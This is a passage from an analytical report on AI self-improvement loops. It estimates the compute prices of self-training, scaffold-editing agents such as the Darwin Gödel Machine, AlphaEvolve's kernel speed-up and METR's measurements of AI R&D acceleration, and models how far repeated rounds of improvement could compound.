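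| Assumption | Attempts per kept solution | Compute for attempts, FLOP | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts not counted | – | – | 0.000014 |
| Every puzzle solved, eight solutions kept | 16 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 0.00009 |
| One puzzle in ten solved, one solution kept | 1,280 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.006 |
| One puzzle in 100 solved, one solution kept | 12,800 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 0.06 |

In the last row, generating the answers takes more compute than all of the model's pretraining, and the ratio is still far below 1. So a compute estimate that leaves out rejected answers can be thousands of times too low without changing the conclusion.

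These ratios compare the second round's compute with the gain from both rounds. If the first round had already raised the CEG to 20, the second would have raised it only to 22, and the ratios for the second round alone would be about ten times higher, up to 0.6 in the last row. Later rounds can therefore yield much less gain per unit of compute than the first.

The comparison behind the CEG also favors self-training. GPT-Neo had no special training for these puzzles, and plain pretraining is an inefficient way to learn them. The test allowed 100 attempts per puzzle, and the interpreter could identify a correct one. Davidson and colleagues expected a smaller gain over a stronger baseline.

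ReST-EM discarded a smaller share of its answers. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, at 2N FLOP per token, and trained on at most ten of them, at 6N FLOP per token. If the solutions were equally long, writing them took at least as much compute as one pass of training.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A model that answers more questions correctly on the first attempt may have learned something new, or it may only have become more consistent at what it could already do. Researchers test this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) ran this test for reinforcement learning on checked answers. They found that the training often improved the first attempt but did not increase the number of problems solved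 in many attempts, and sometimes reduced it.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a model solves problem A in 1% of attempts and problem B in 0.5%. Training raises A to 50% but lowers B to zero. The average chance of solving a problem is then:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.75% | 82% |
| After training | 25% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can now solve only one of the two problems. It has gained no new ability, but it saves a lot of inference compute on A because a correct answer now takes two attempts on average instead of 100.

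Several results already described agree with Yue and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model left the share of problems solved within 64 attempts unchanged, and in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues it hardly helped the larger models when they had 16 attempts. Song and colleagues found that self-training raised success within a few attempts from round to round but lowered success within many attempts. ReST-EM is an exception. Its trained model did better at every number of attempts tested, though its lead was usually largest with one attempt.

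The dispute matters for self-improvement because a loop that only makes existing abilities more reliable can improve a model only so far. It can bring the model's success rate on the first attempt closer to the rate the starting model reaches when allowed many attempts, but further rounds cannot raise it above that rate.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that the ceiling comes from the choice of problems. The model never solves the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, so they produce no reward to learn from. A curriculum that builds up to hard problems through easier ones could get around this. In STaR's addition experiment, for example, GPT-J without hints generally did badly on sums of one length until it could do the next shorter length. After further training that added longer sums, it also solved many sums with nine or ten digits, which it had never seen.

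SGS takes this approach much further by writing its own intermediate problems. It passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that these problems taught the solver something it would not have learned from the original theorems alone. However, this result does not come from the comparison Yue and colleagues made, which would give the starting model as many attempts as the trained one had.

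Theory also suggests that the answer depends on the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of choices between simple operations, with a reward only for the final answer. Training favours the correct operation if choosing it makes a right final answer more likely. Suppose a model usually fails at the later steps, so a correct first step leads to the right answer only 10% of the time, while a guess among five options is right 20% of the time. Rewarding right answers then teaches the model to guess. The paper proves that training can fail this way even on very simple combinations of steps if the starting model is poor.

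Both sides could therefore be right under different conditions. Training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes existing skills more reliable, while training on a well-chosen sequence of problems can extend those skills if the starting model is good enough to benefit from it.

### How the loop goes wrong

The loop tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, because each round makes common correct answers more common and rare ones rarer. The next round then has a narrower range of answers to select from. Song and colleagues suggest that the verifier may also reject unusual but correct answers, so that the model settles on a wrong one. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning called entropy collapse, in which a model becomes too confident early in training and stops exploring.

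Problems can lose variety too. Haluptzok and colleagues sorted puzzles into eight types and measured how evenly each source covered them, on a scale where 3 is perfectly even. The human-written puzzles scored 2.85, Codex's scored 2.69, and the smallest GPT-Neo's scored 2.28. Small models may therefore run out of useful practice problems sooner.

A weak verifier can reinforce errors. An answer key checks only the final answer, so it accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. This is common in multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among five options is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried to get more training data by sampling more varied answers, but this produced more right answers from bad reasoning and consistently worse models. Singh and colleagues found that STaR's hints also made the model reach the right answer through wrong reasoning more often.

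Models grade their own work especially leniently. When Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. A model trained on its own mistakes will make them more often. The retrained model is also the verifier in the next round, and it may be no better at catching those mistakes.

STaR rewards right answers but never teaches the model to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. *EpiCaR* (2026) says that this approach often makes a model's stated confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. That is a problem if later rounds use confidence to select answers.

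Training on unfiltered output removes even a weak check. Something that appears on average once in 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000. A model trained only on that sample may never produce it, and the next model, trained on its output, then cannot recover it. Errors can also accumulate from one model to the next. Song and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which models trained on their own output got worse, and others in which a reliable verifier prevented this.

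Unfiltered synthetic data can still help. Training on the unverified Codex puzzles nearly tripled the largest GPT-Neo's score, although Codex was the stronger model. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, found that a model with a fixed supply of human text could improve its own pretraining by generating more text from it, without a stronger model to imitate. That synthetic data is anchored to human text, unlike the data in a loop that trains only on its own output.

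## Agents that rewrite their own software or speed up training

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Much of its ability depends on its scaffold, so it can improve while its model stays the same. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes an agent as

A = (θ, Σ)

where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. Loops that retrain a model on its own answers change θ. An agent that edits its own code changes Σ and leaves θ alone. An agent can also speed up AI development by improving the code or methods that developers use to train the next model. Editing a scaffold requires no training run, while a better training method saves compute only when someone trains another model.

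### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented scaffold loop comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one, and repeats these steps:

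1. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent add the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, the most promising agents also attempt another 140.
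5. Add the new agent to the archive if it still works, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The starting agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model throughout. In a separate run with o3-mini solving the tasks, the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

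The DGM learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a specific piece of text. It also began to retry when an attempt changed no source code, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. This last change is the same sampling and selection that helps with mathematics problems, so part of the gain came from using more inference on each task. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents generally cost more to run.

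To see which parts of the design mattered, they ran weaker versions of it:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. The full system gained 11 points more, and this difference is the evidence for self-improvement in the strict sense, in which a better agent is also better at making the next one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the run with only the starting agent making changes cost about $10,000. Some of the extra cost came from better editing. In the full run, 51% of the new agents could still edit code,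 compared with 33% in the other run, so more of them went on to the longer tests.

The archive mattered at least as much. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the gain look larger than it is. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the subset used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, which cuts the gain from 24 points to 16.5. The starting agent was also deliberately simple. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model. The DGM had therefore roughly caught up with what people had already built, although it did so in about two weeks without human engineers.

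### The price of a better scaffold

Anthropic has not published the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company can calculate an exact price ratio for the DGM. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is also missing. It could be estimated from how much the score rises when a more heavily trained model is put in the starting scaffold, but the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 19.0% there, slightly less than its predecessor. Because the starting scaffold was too weak a baseline, that trend would make the CEG unbounded, meaning that no amount of extra training would match the DGM's gain.

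A rough range is still possible. At $2 per GPU-hour and the 10^18 useful FLOP per hour assumed earlier, $22,000 buys 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, since the prices that Anthropic charges cover more than computation. The price ratio would then be:

| Assumed training compute | If the CEG is 1.5 | If the CEG is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.022 | 0.0012 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.0022 | 0.00012 |
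| 10^26 FLOP | 0.00022 | 0.000012 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 1,800, but all are far below 1. They exclude the extra inference the improved agent needs on every later task.

Agents can need much more inference compute every time they run. Davidson and colleagues estimated a CEG above 10 for agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They compared LATS, an agent that searches over alternative solutions, with an ordinary model that saw a few worked examples. LATS needed no extra training but used about 80 times the inference compute, or 1.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. Since this replaced at least one OOM of training compute, the exchange rate was at most 1.9 OOMs of inference per OOM of training. This is close to the rate of about 2 that Villalobos and Atkinson found for repeated sampling when answers are easy to check.

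In the earlier example, for its first 15 billion answers, a 100-billion-parameter model that wrote answers 30 times as long used less total compute than an equally good model with ten times the training. For an agent that multiplies inference by 80, that limit falls to about 5 billion answers. Such a scaffold therefore takes less compute than extra training if the aim is to demonstrate a capability, but more if the aim is to offer it to everyone.

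### When a newer model arrives

A developer who replaces the model can keep the scaffold, but the gain may not carry over. Zhang and colleagues put other models into the scaffolds that the DGM had found:

| Benchmark and model | Starting scaffold | DGM's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
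| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model gained 40.5 points, more than the model the DGM had used in its search. Zhang and colleagues take the results on both benchmarks as evidence that the improvements generalise, but on Polyglot the Claude models gained only 1.2 or 1.3 points, about three exercises out of 225. The Polyglot gains may be small because the scaffold mainly corrected weaknesses of o3-mini, which had solved less than half as many exercises as either Claude model in the starting scaffold.

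Scaffolds also transferred between benchmarks, though unevenly. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

A tool that lets a model see part of a file can help any model that works with long files, but an instruction to check for an empty answer is useless to a model that already checks. Developers can also train a model on the habits that a scaffold used to impose, which makes the scaffold's advantage part of the next model's baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out only four months after the version of 3.5 used in the search, so the experiment does not show how well a scaffold works over several generations of models. A developer could rerun the search for each new model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one.

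### Later scaffold loops

Testing accounted for most of the DGM's cost. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so if 41 of the 80 new agents got that far, those tests cost about $14,000 of the $22,000 total. Several successors therefore try to learn more from each test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a direct successor, chooses parents by the estimated potential of all their descendants instead of their own scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), from August, uses records of past attempts across different tasks and family lines to provide more evidence for each change without additional tests. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, from November, treats the scaffold as source code that can be inspected before running any benchmark, but acknowledges that inspection cannot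 establish how well the agent will perform.

Other systems let the loop change more. The DGM could not alter its own rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *SIA* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents that can edit the procedure by which it makes edits, while its model stays fixed. The SIA system updates both the scaffold and the model's parameters. Live-SWE-agent, which the survey also covers, builds new tools for itself while it works on a problem, without a separate search beforehand.

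A fixed model probably limits any loop that changes only the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that returns diminish as long as an agent chooses from a fixed set of possible changes. Rewriting its tools, tests and way of dividing up tasks can enlarge that set, which postpones the limit without removing it. In tests of 30 agents built on one family of models, most agents failed on 23 of 55 tasks, and there was at least one task that all 30 failed. On a public coding benchmark, the gain from each further round of revision shrank towards zero. The remaining tasks were also fewer and harder, so this decline does not prove that there is a limit. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test the argument but has not run it.

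### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

Improvements to training can carry over to later models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that improves programs whose results a computer can score. A fast Gemini model proposes many changes, and a stronger one proposes fewer but better ones. Automated evaluators run and score each new program, and a database stores the programs and selects which ones to build on. The process resembles the DGM's, but AlphaEvolve modifies a program chosen by people rather than its own code.

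One of those programs was a kernel, a small routine that carries out a heavy calculation on the chip. This one multiplies large matrices for Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the calculation, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel takes 19% less time, and it must have accounted for about 5% of training time before the change. Speeding up this kernel alone therefore couldn't have cut training time by more than about 5%.

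For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a 1% saving is equivalent to 10^24 FLOP, and it recurs on every similar run. The saving is in hardware time, because the faster kernel does essentially the same arithmetic and the run still performs about 10^26 FLOP. At 10^18 useful FLOP per GPU-hour, the run takes 100 million GPU-hours, and the new kernel frees one million of them for other work.

AlphaEvolve's saving is a compute-equivalent gain of only about 1.01, but the search can quickly save more compute than it uses. Google DeepMind does not say how much compute the search used. If it took 10^22 FLOP, that would be 1% of the compute saved in one such training run and 0.1% of the compute saved in ten. The search would have to use a million GPU-hours to cancel the saving from a single run. AlphaEvolve also cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

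AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so finding a faster way to train Gemini is a form of self-improvement. The feedback is weak, because halving the training time would take 69 separate reductions of 1%, and each would be harder to find once the agent had improved the most obvious routines. At Google, AlphaEvolve has also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and has sped up another kernel that many language models use by up to 32.5%.

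Reported savings are much larger outside the leading language models. In a May follow-up, Google DeepMind (2026) says that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make training and using its models of atomic forces about four times as fast. Google Cloud reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of its own models. Both accounts come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve. The code for these specialised models may also have had more room for improvement because fewer engineers had worked on it.

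### Agents on small training runs

Language-model training is also a standard test for newer agents. The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, included a constrained version called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun among its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5. In a separate November evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on Mythos 5.2's strong performance on this speedrun and information from Anthropic, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

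METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up is relative to working with Opus 4.6 rather than working unaided. It measures how quickly people found the improvements, not how much compute the improved script saves.

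Whether such savings hold in larger runs depends on their source. A kernel that does the same calculation faster should keep its advantage in a larger run that uses similarly shaped matrices on the same chips. A new learning rule or network design changes what the model learns from each operation, and its advantage may grow, shrink or reverse with scale. Both kinds of change can improve a speedrun time, but speedruns test them only on a small model. AlphaEvolve's 1% is much less impressive than a large speedrun gain, but Google measured it in training Gemini itself.

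### METR's findings on research ability

METR published two broader sets of results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The progress is clearest on tasks with checkable answers, which loops like AlphaEvolve's depend on.

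Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also says that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating suggests progress, but it is hard to reconcile with the staff's view of the results. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction calls for similar judgement, and the results of that choice can take months to appear.

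The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Performance on real work may also lag behind these horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures for actual use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

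For METR's other study, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, benchmark scores and speed-ups from AI, and to staff for interviews. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

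Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Company rules that are triggered by a model's research ability depend on assessments like this one.

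A faster rate of progress is also different from a compute-equivalent gain, although one can imply the other. Suppose better methods used to be worth a threefold increase in training compute each year. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, doubling the rate of progress would make a year of better methods worth 3 × 3 = 9 times the compute. A full comparison would also have to include the compute that the agents and their experiments used to produce the extra factor of three.

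### Whether ideas or experiments set the pace

How far these loops can accelerate depends on what limits research. If the main limit is the number of people who can think of improvements and write the code, thousands of capable agents could speed up progress enormously. If the main limit is the compute needed to test ideas, the agents would spend most of their time waiting for results.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let e be the share of research time spent waiting for experiments, and suppose that agents do everything else a times as fast. Then

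speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/a)

| Share of time spent on experiments | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

On this model, AI can produce a twofold speed-up only if experiments take at most half of the time. METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore evidence against a severe bottleneck, but it is consistent with a loop that is either near its limit or far from it. At the lower end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold speed-up, experiments could take up to 77% of the time. Anthropic may also have increased its compute for experiments over the same period, which would have raised the limit without help from AI.

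The model assumes that experiments cannot get faster, but agents can speed them up. A better kernel speeds up test runs as well as the final training run. Agents may also design more informative experiments or stop unpromising ones early. Most importantly, they can test ideas on small models and extrapolate. The 10^24 FLOP saved by AlphaEvolve's kernel in the example above would be enough for a million training runs of 10^18 FLOP each, but only one run at a hundredth of full scale.

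Small experiments can mislead, however, because some improvements barely show at small scale. In the *Origin* study of algorithmic progress, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew about fourfold between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP. On that trend, the advantage would disappear at around 10^13 FLOP. Extrapolating from two points is unreliable, but an agent that tested the two designs only at that scale might have discarded the Transformer, which every leading language model is based on.

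Shorter runs can hide gains in the same way. Several of KataGo's techniques were still becoming more useful when Wu's two-day tests ended, and a short test would have led Khatri and colleagues to wrongly prefer a tighter limit on answer length. Their fitted curves partly address this problem, because curves fitted to the first half of a long run predicted the second half.

Self-improvement loops of this kind should do best at improvements that a small test can detect, such as faster kernels. For changes to how a model learns, agents can produce ideas faster than a developer can afford to test them at full scale, so the value of extra ideas depends on how well small training runs predict the results of large ones.

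## What the cases share and where their prices differ

The table compares the gains from the cases so far, which are reported in Elo points, test scores and hours of training time. It gives an exchange rate where users pay for a gain each time they use it, and a price ratio where a developer pays once.

| Case | Gain | Cost, who pays and how often | Exchange rate or price ratio | Range tested and plateau | Basis |
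|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in Hex | About 425 Elo per OOM of search | More search; player, every move | Rate 1.18 | 1 to 512 nodes; ratings level off | Measured |
| Search in poker | Matches 110 to 140 times as many groups of hands | A new strategy; player, every hand | None | Search on or off only | Not convertible |
| AlphaGo Zero's loop | Random play to 3,055 Elo, or 5,185 with search | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP; developer, once | None | 40 days; network stopped catching up with its search | Not convertible |
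| Search by PaLM 2-S* on MATH | Rivals a model 14 times larger on easier questions | Up to 258 times the inference; user, every question | No single rate | Up to 256 solutions; little progress on the hardest fifth | Measured |
| GPT-3 with a verifier | CEG above 26 | 200 times the inference; user, every question | Rate at most 1.6 | 100 solutions | Lower bound on gain |
| Reasoning models | CEG about 10 (1 to 100) | Under 20% more training, developer, once; up to 30 times the tokens, user, every answer | Ratio below 0.022, training only | CEG about 1 on many factual questions | Estimated |
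| R1 distilled into 32 billion parameters | CEG of 10 | Examples and fine-tuning; developer, once per student | Ratio 0.00023, or 0.09 with the teacher | One generation; student below teacher | Gain assumed |
| Self-written Python puzzles | CEG above 22 | Attempts and fine-tuning; developer, every round | Ratio 0.00009 to 0.06 | Two rounds; second gain small | Lower bound on gain |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | $22,000, developer, once; dearer runs, user, every task | None | 80 rounds | Not convertible |
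| AlphaEvolve's kernel | 1% less training time | Unpublished; developer, once | Ratio 0.01 if the search took 10^22 FLOP | At most about 5% from this kernel | Gain measured, cost assumed |

Hex is the only case in which a researcher varied both training and search over more than two orders of magnitude. Most of the other figures rest on a few data points, an assumed gain or a bound.

Three of the gains can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute. Brown and Sandholm did not report the compute behind their larger poker strategies, and more training of the baseline might never match the gains from AlphaGo Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

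### Testing Ord's formula

Ord proposes a rule of thumb for putting training and inference on one scale:

effective OOMs = pretraining OOMs + 0.7 × inference OOMs

The coefficient comes from a range of 0.5 to 1, which Ord took from Jones's Hex experiments and the survey by Villalobos and Atkinson. It is the inverse of an exchange rate, so other measurements can test it. The last two columns apply each value to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, first with 10,000 times the usual inference and then with only 1.5 OOMs of it usable:

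| Evidence | Exchange rate | Coefficient | Effective FLOP, 4 OOMs usable | Effective FLOP, 1.5 OOMs usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 1.43 | 0.70 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Hex | 1.18 | 0.85 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| GPQA Diamond, stated rate | 1.40 | 0.71 | 7.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPQA Diamond, rate from token counts | 1.16 | 0.86 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The GPQA Diamond rows come from Ruiloba Portilla, whose stated rate does not match the token counts it is based on. Two older cases give lower bounds on the coefficient of 0.6 for GPT-3 with a verifier and 0.5 for the LATS programming agent.

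The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hex is one of the sources of the rule, so it cannot independently confirm the rule. The GPQA Diamond figures come from one score on one test, and the training-compute groups are wide enough on their own to allow a coefficient anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3.

The rows also use different units, FLOP for the Hex rate and tokens for the GPQA Diamond rate. Under the compute-optimal rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute uses 3.2 times less compute per token, so the increase in inference it needs to match the larger model is 0.5 OOMs greater in tokens than in FLOP. If Hex networks grew in the same way, their rate of 1.18 would become 1.68 and the coefficient would be 0.60. Epoch AI's rate of about 1 would become about 1.5, giving a coefficient of 0.67, close to Ord's figure. Coefficients from 0.6 to 0.9 are therefore defensible, depending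 on the unit.

This uncertainty matters little to a developer dividing up a compute budget. Across Ord's whole range of 0.5 to 1, Epoch AI's rule for the most efficient split allocates between half and two thirds of total compute to training.

The plateau changes the answer by a factor of 56, while the choice of coefficient in the table changes it by less than a factor of 5. With the rule of thumb, four usable OOMs of inference raise a 10^24 FLOP model to the equivalent of 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. If performance levels off after 1.5 OOMs, the same model reaches only about 10^25, and the other 2.5 OOMs add nothing.

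Evidence on where the plateau lies is mixed. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus in public test results slightly weaken the worry that a 10^24 FLOP model could match a 10^27 FLOP one, but did not study repeated sampling with filtering, which could delay a plateau. Ord points to a chart on which scores keep rising from OpenAI's o1-mini to o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute, but these are different models, so training explains part of the rise. In the essay on reinforcement learning, Ord adds that some combinations of model, method and test level off below a score of 80%.

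### Four reasons the prices differ

Search helps most where good results can be identified reliably, as they can by the rules in Hex. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derived a formula for the chance of submitting a right answer when verifiers make repeated mistakes and models share blind spots. A planner based on this formula came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible allocation on seven benchmarks, using data from 26 models and 175 agent systems. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. A single coefficient for the value of inference is also a fixed rule, and it leaves out the verifier.

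Difficulty matters relative to the model, not in absolute terms. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then after k attempts one more raises the chance of success by

p(1 − p)^k

which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). A tenth attempt adds 3.9 percentage points on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time. It adds only 0.1 points if the model solves the problem half the time, because it has probably succeeded already, and also only 0.1 points if the success rate is 0.1%. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) finds that giving harder problems more attempts is close to optimal when a model solves most of them. When the model fails on most of them, the same policy captures almost none of the available gain.

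Reuse decides how many answers share a one-off cost. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) calculates the number of output tokens at which extra training pays for itself:

break-even tokens = extra training compute / compute saved per token

Suppose 10^24 FLOP of extra training lets a developer replace a model with one of equal quality that has 20 billion fewer parameters. Running the smaller model takes 4 × 10^10 fewer FLOP per token, so the savings equal the extra training compute after 25 trillion tokens. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, reflects this kind of trade.

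How broadly a gain transfers affects its value more than its cost. Suppose a technique has a CEG of 10 on a fifth of the tasks that matter to a developer and a CEG of 1 on the rest. The average gain is 0.2 OOMs, or a factor of 1.6, and the price ratio is about 15 times what it would be with a CEG of 10 on every task. For reasoning training, this would raise the limit from 0.022 to about 0.34. A developer who only needs mathematics can use 0.022.

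### When inference beats more training

Several simplified models of learning show how these factors combine, because researchers can solve their equations exactly or nearly so. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a system that learns a linear rule from noisy examples, makes k guesses about a new case and submits the one a judge prefers. With a perfect judge and many guesses, the error is about

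(πs²/k²) × exp(Δ²/s²)

where s is the spread of the guesses and Δ is the distance between their average and the right answer. Doubling the number of guesses always divides the error by four. The benefit of training depends on where the system starts. If Δ is three times s, halving it by further training lowers the error as much as making 29 times as many guesses would. If Δ is only 0.3 times s, halving it is worth just 3% more guesses. A badly mistaken system should therefore train more, and a nearly correct one should guess more.

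But if the judge's assessments differ enough from the truth, the error falls at first and then rises as the system makes more guesses, so there is a best number of guesses. The advantage of inference also shrinks as the task gets noisier. Halder and Pehlevan likewise found a best number when a weak 7-billion-parameter judge chose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to school mathematics problems. With a much better judge, which checked each step, the error fell almost steadily as the number of answers grew.

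Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, asks how training changes the returns to repeated attempts. In this model some problems are intrinsically harder than others, the verifier is perfect, and the failure rate after k attempts falls roughly as

k^(−b), with b = min(β, γ)

Here β depends only on how many very hard problems there are, and γ rises as training reduces the system's error. If training raises b from 0.5 to 1, cutting failures tenfold takes 10 times as many attempts instead of 100 times as many. Once γ exceeds β, more training no longer makes the curve steeper, so Levi recommends training until b stops rising and then adding attempts. In a small test that fine-tuned a language model on 10 to 6,309 solutions to school mathematics problems, b rose and then levelled off as predicted.

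Ord's formula has no such interaction, since an OOM of inference adds 0.7 no matter how well trained the model is. The loss formula of Roberts and colleagues has the same limitation because its sampling term doesn't include model size or training data. Their accuracy formula avoids this by letting training change how success rates vary between questions.

The best way to use inference can change too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a random walk through a network of skills. Its equations reproduce the linear rise of accuracy with the logarithm of compute. They also imply that whether one long chain of reasoning works better than many separate attempts depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability. An exchange rate for one method may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

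### How far repeated rounds can go

The prices above are mostly for one improvement, while a loop repeats it. Suppose the first round gains g OOMs of effective training compute, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. For r below 1, the total approaches

g / (1 − r)

With g = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the limit is 1.25 OOMs, or about 18-fold. At r = 1 or above, this formula sets no limit. The table keeps g at 0.5, so that the first round is worth 3.2 times the training compute:

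| r | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5-fold | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.6 | 10-fold | 17-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.8 | 17-fold | 170-fold | 320-fold |
| 0.9 | 23-fold | 1,800-fold | 100,000-fold |
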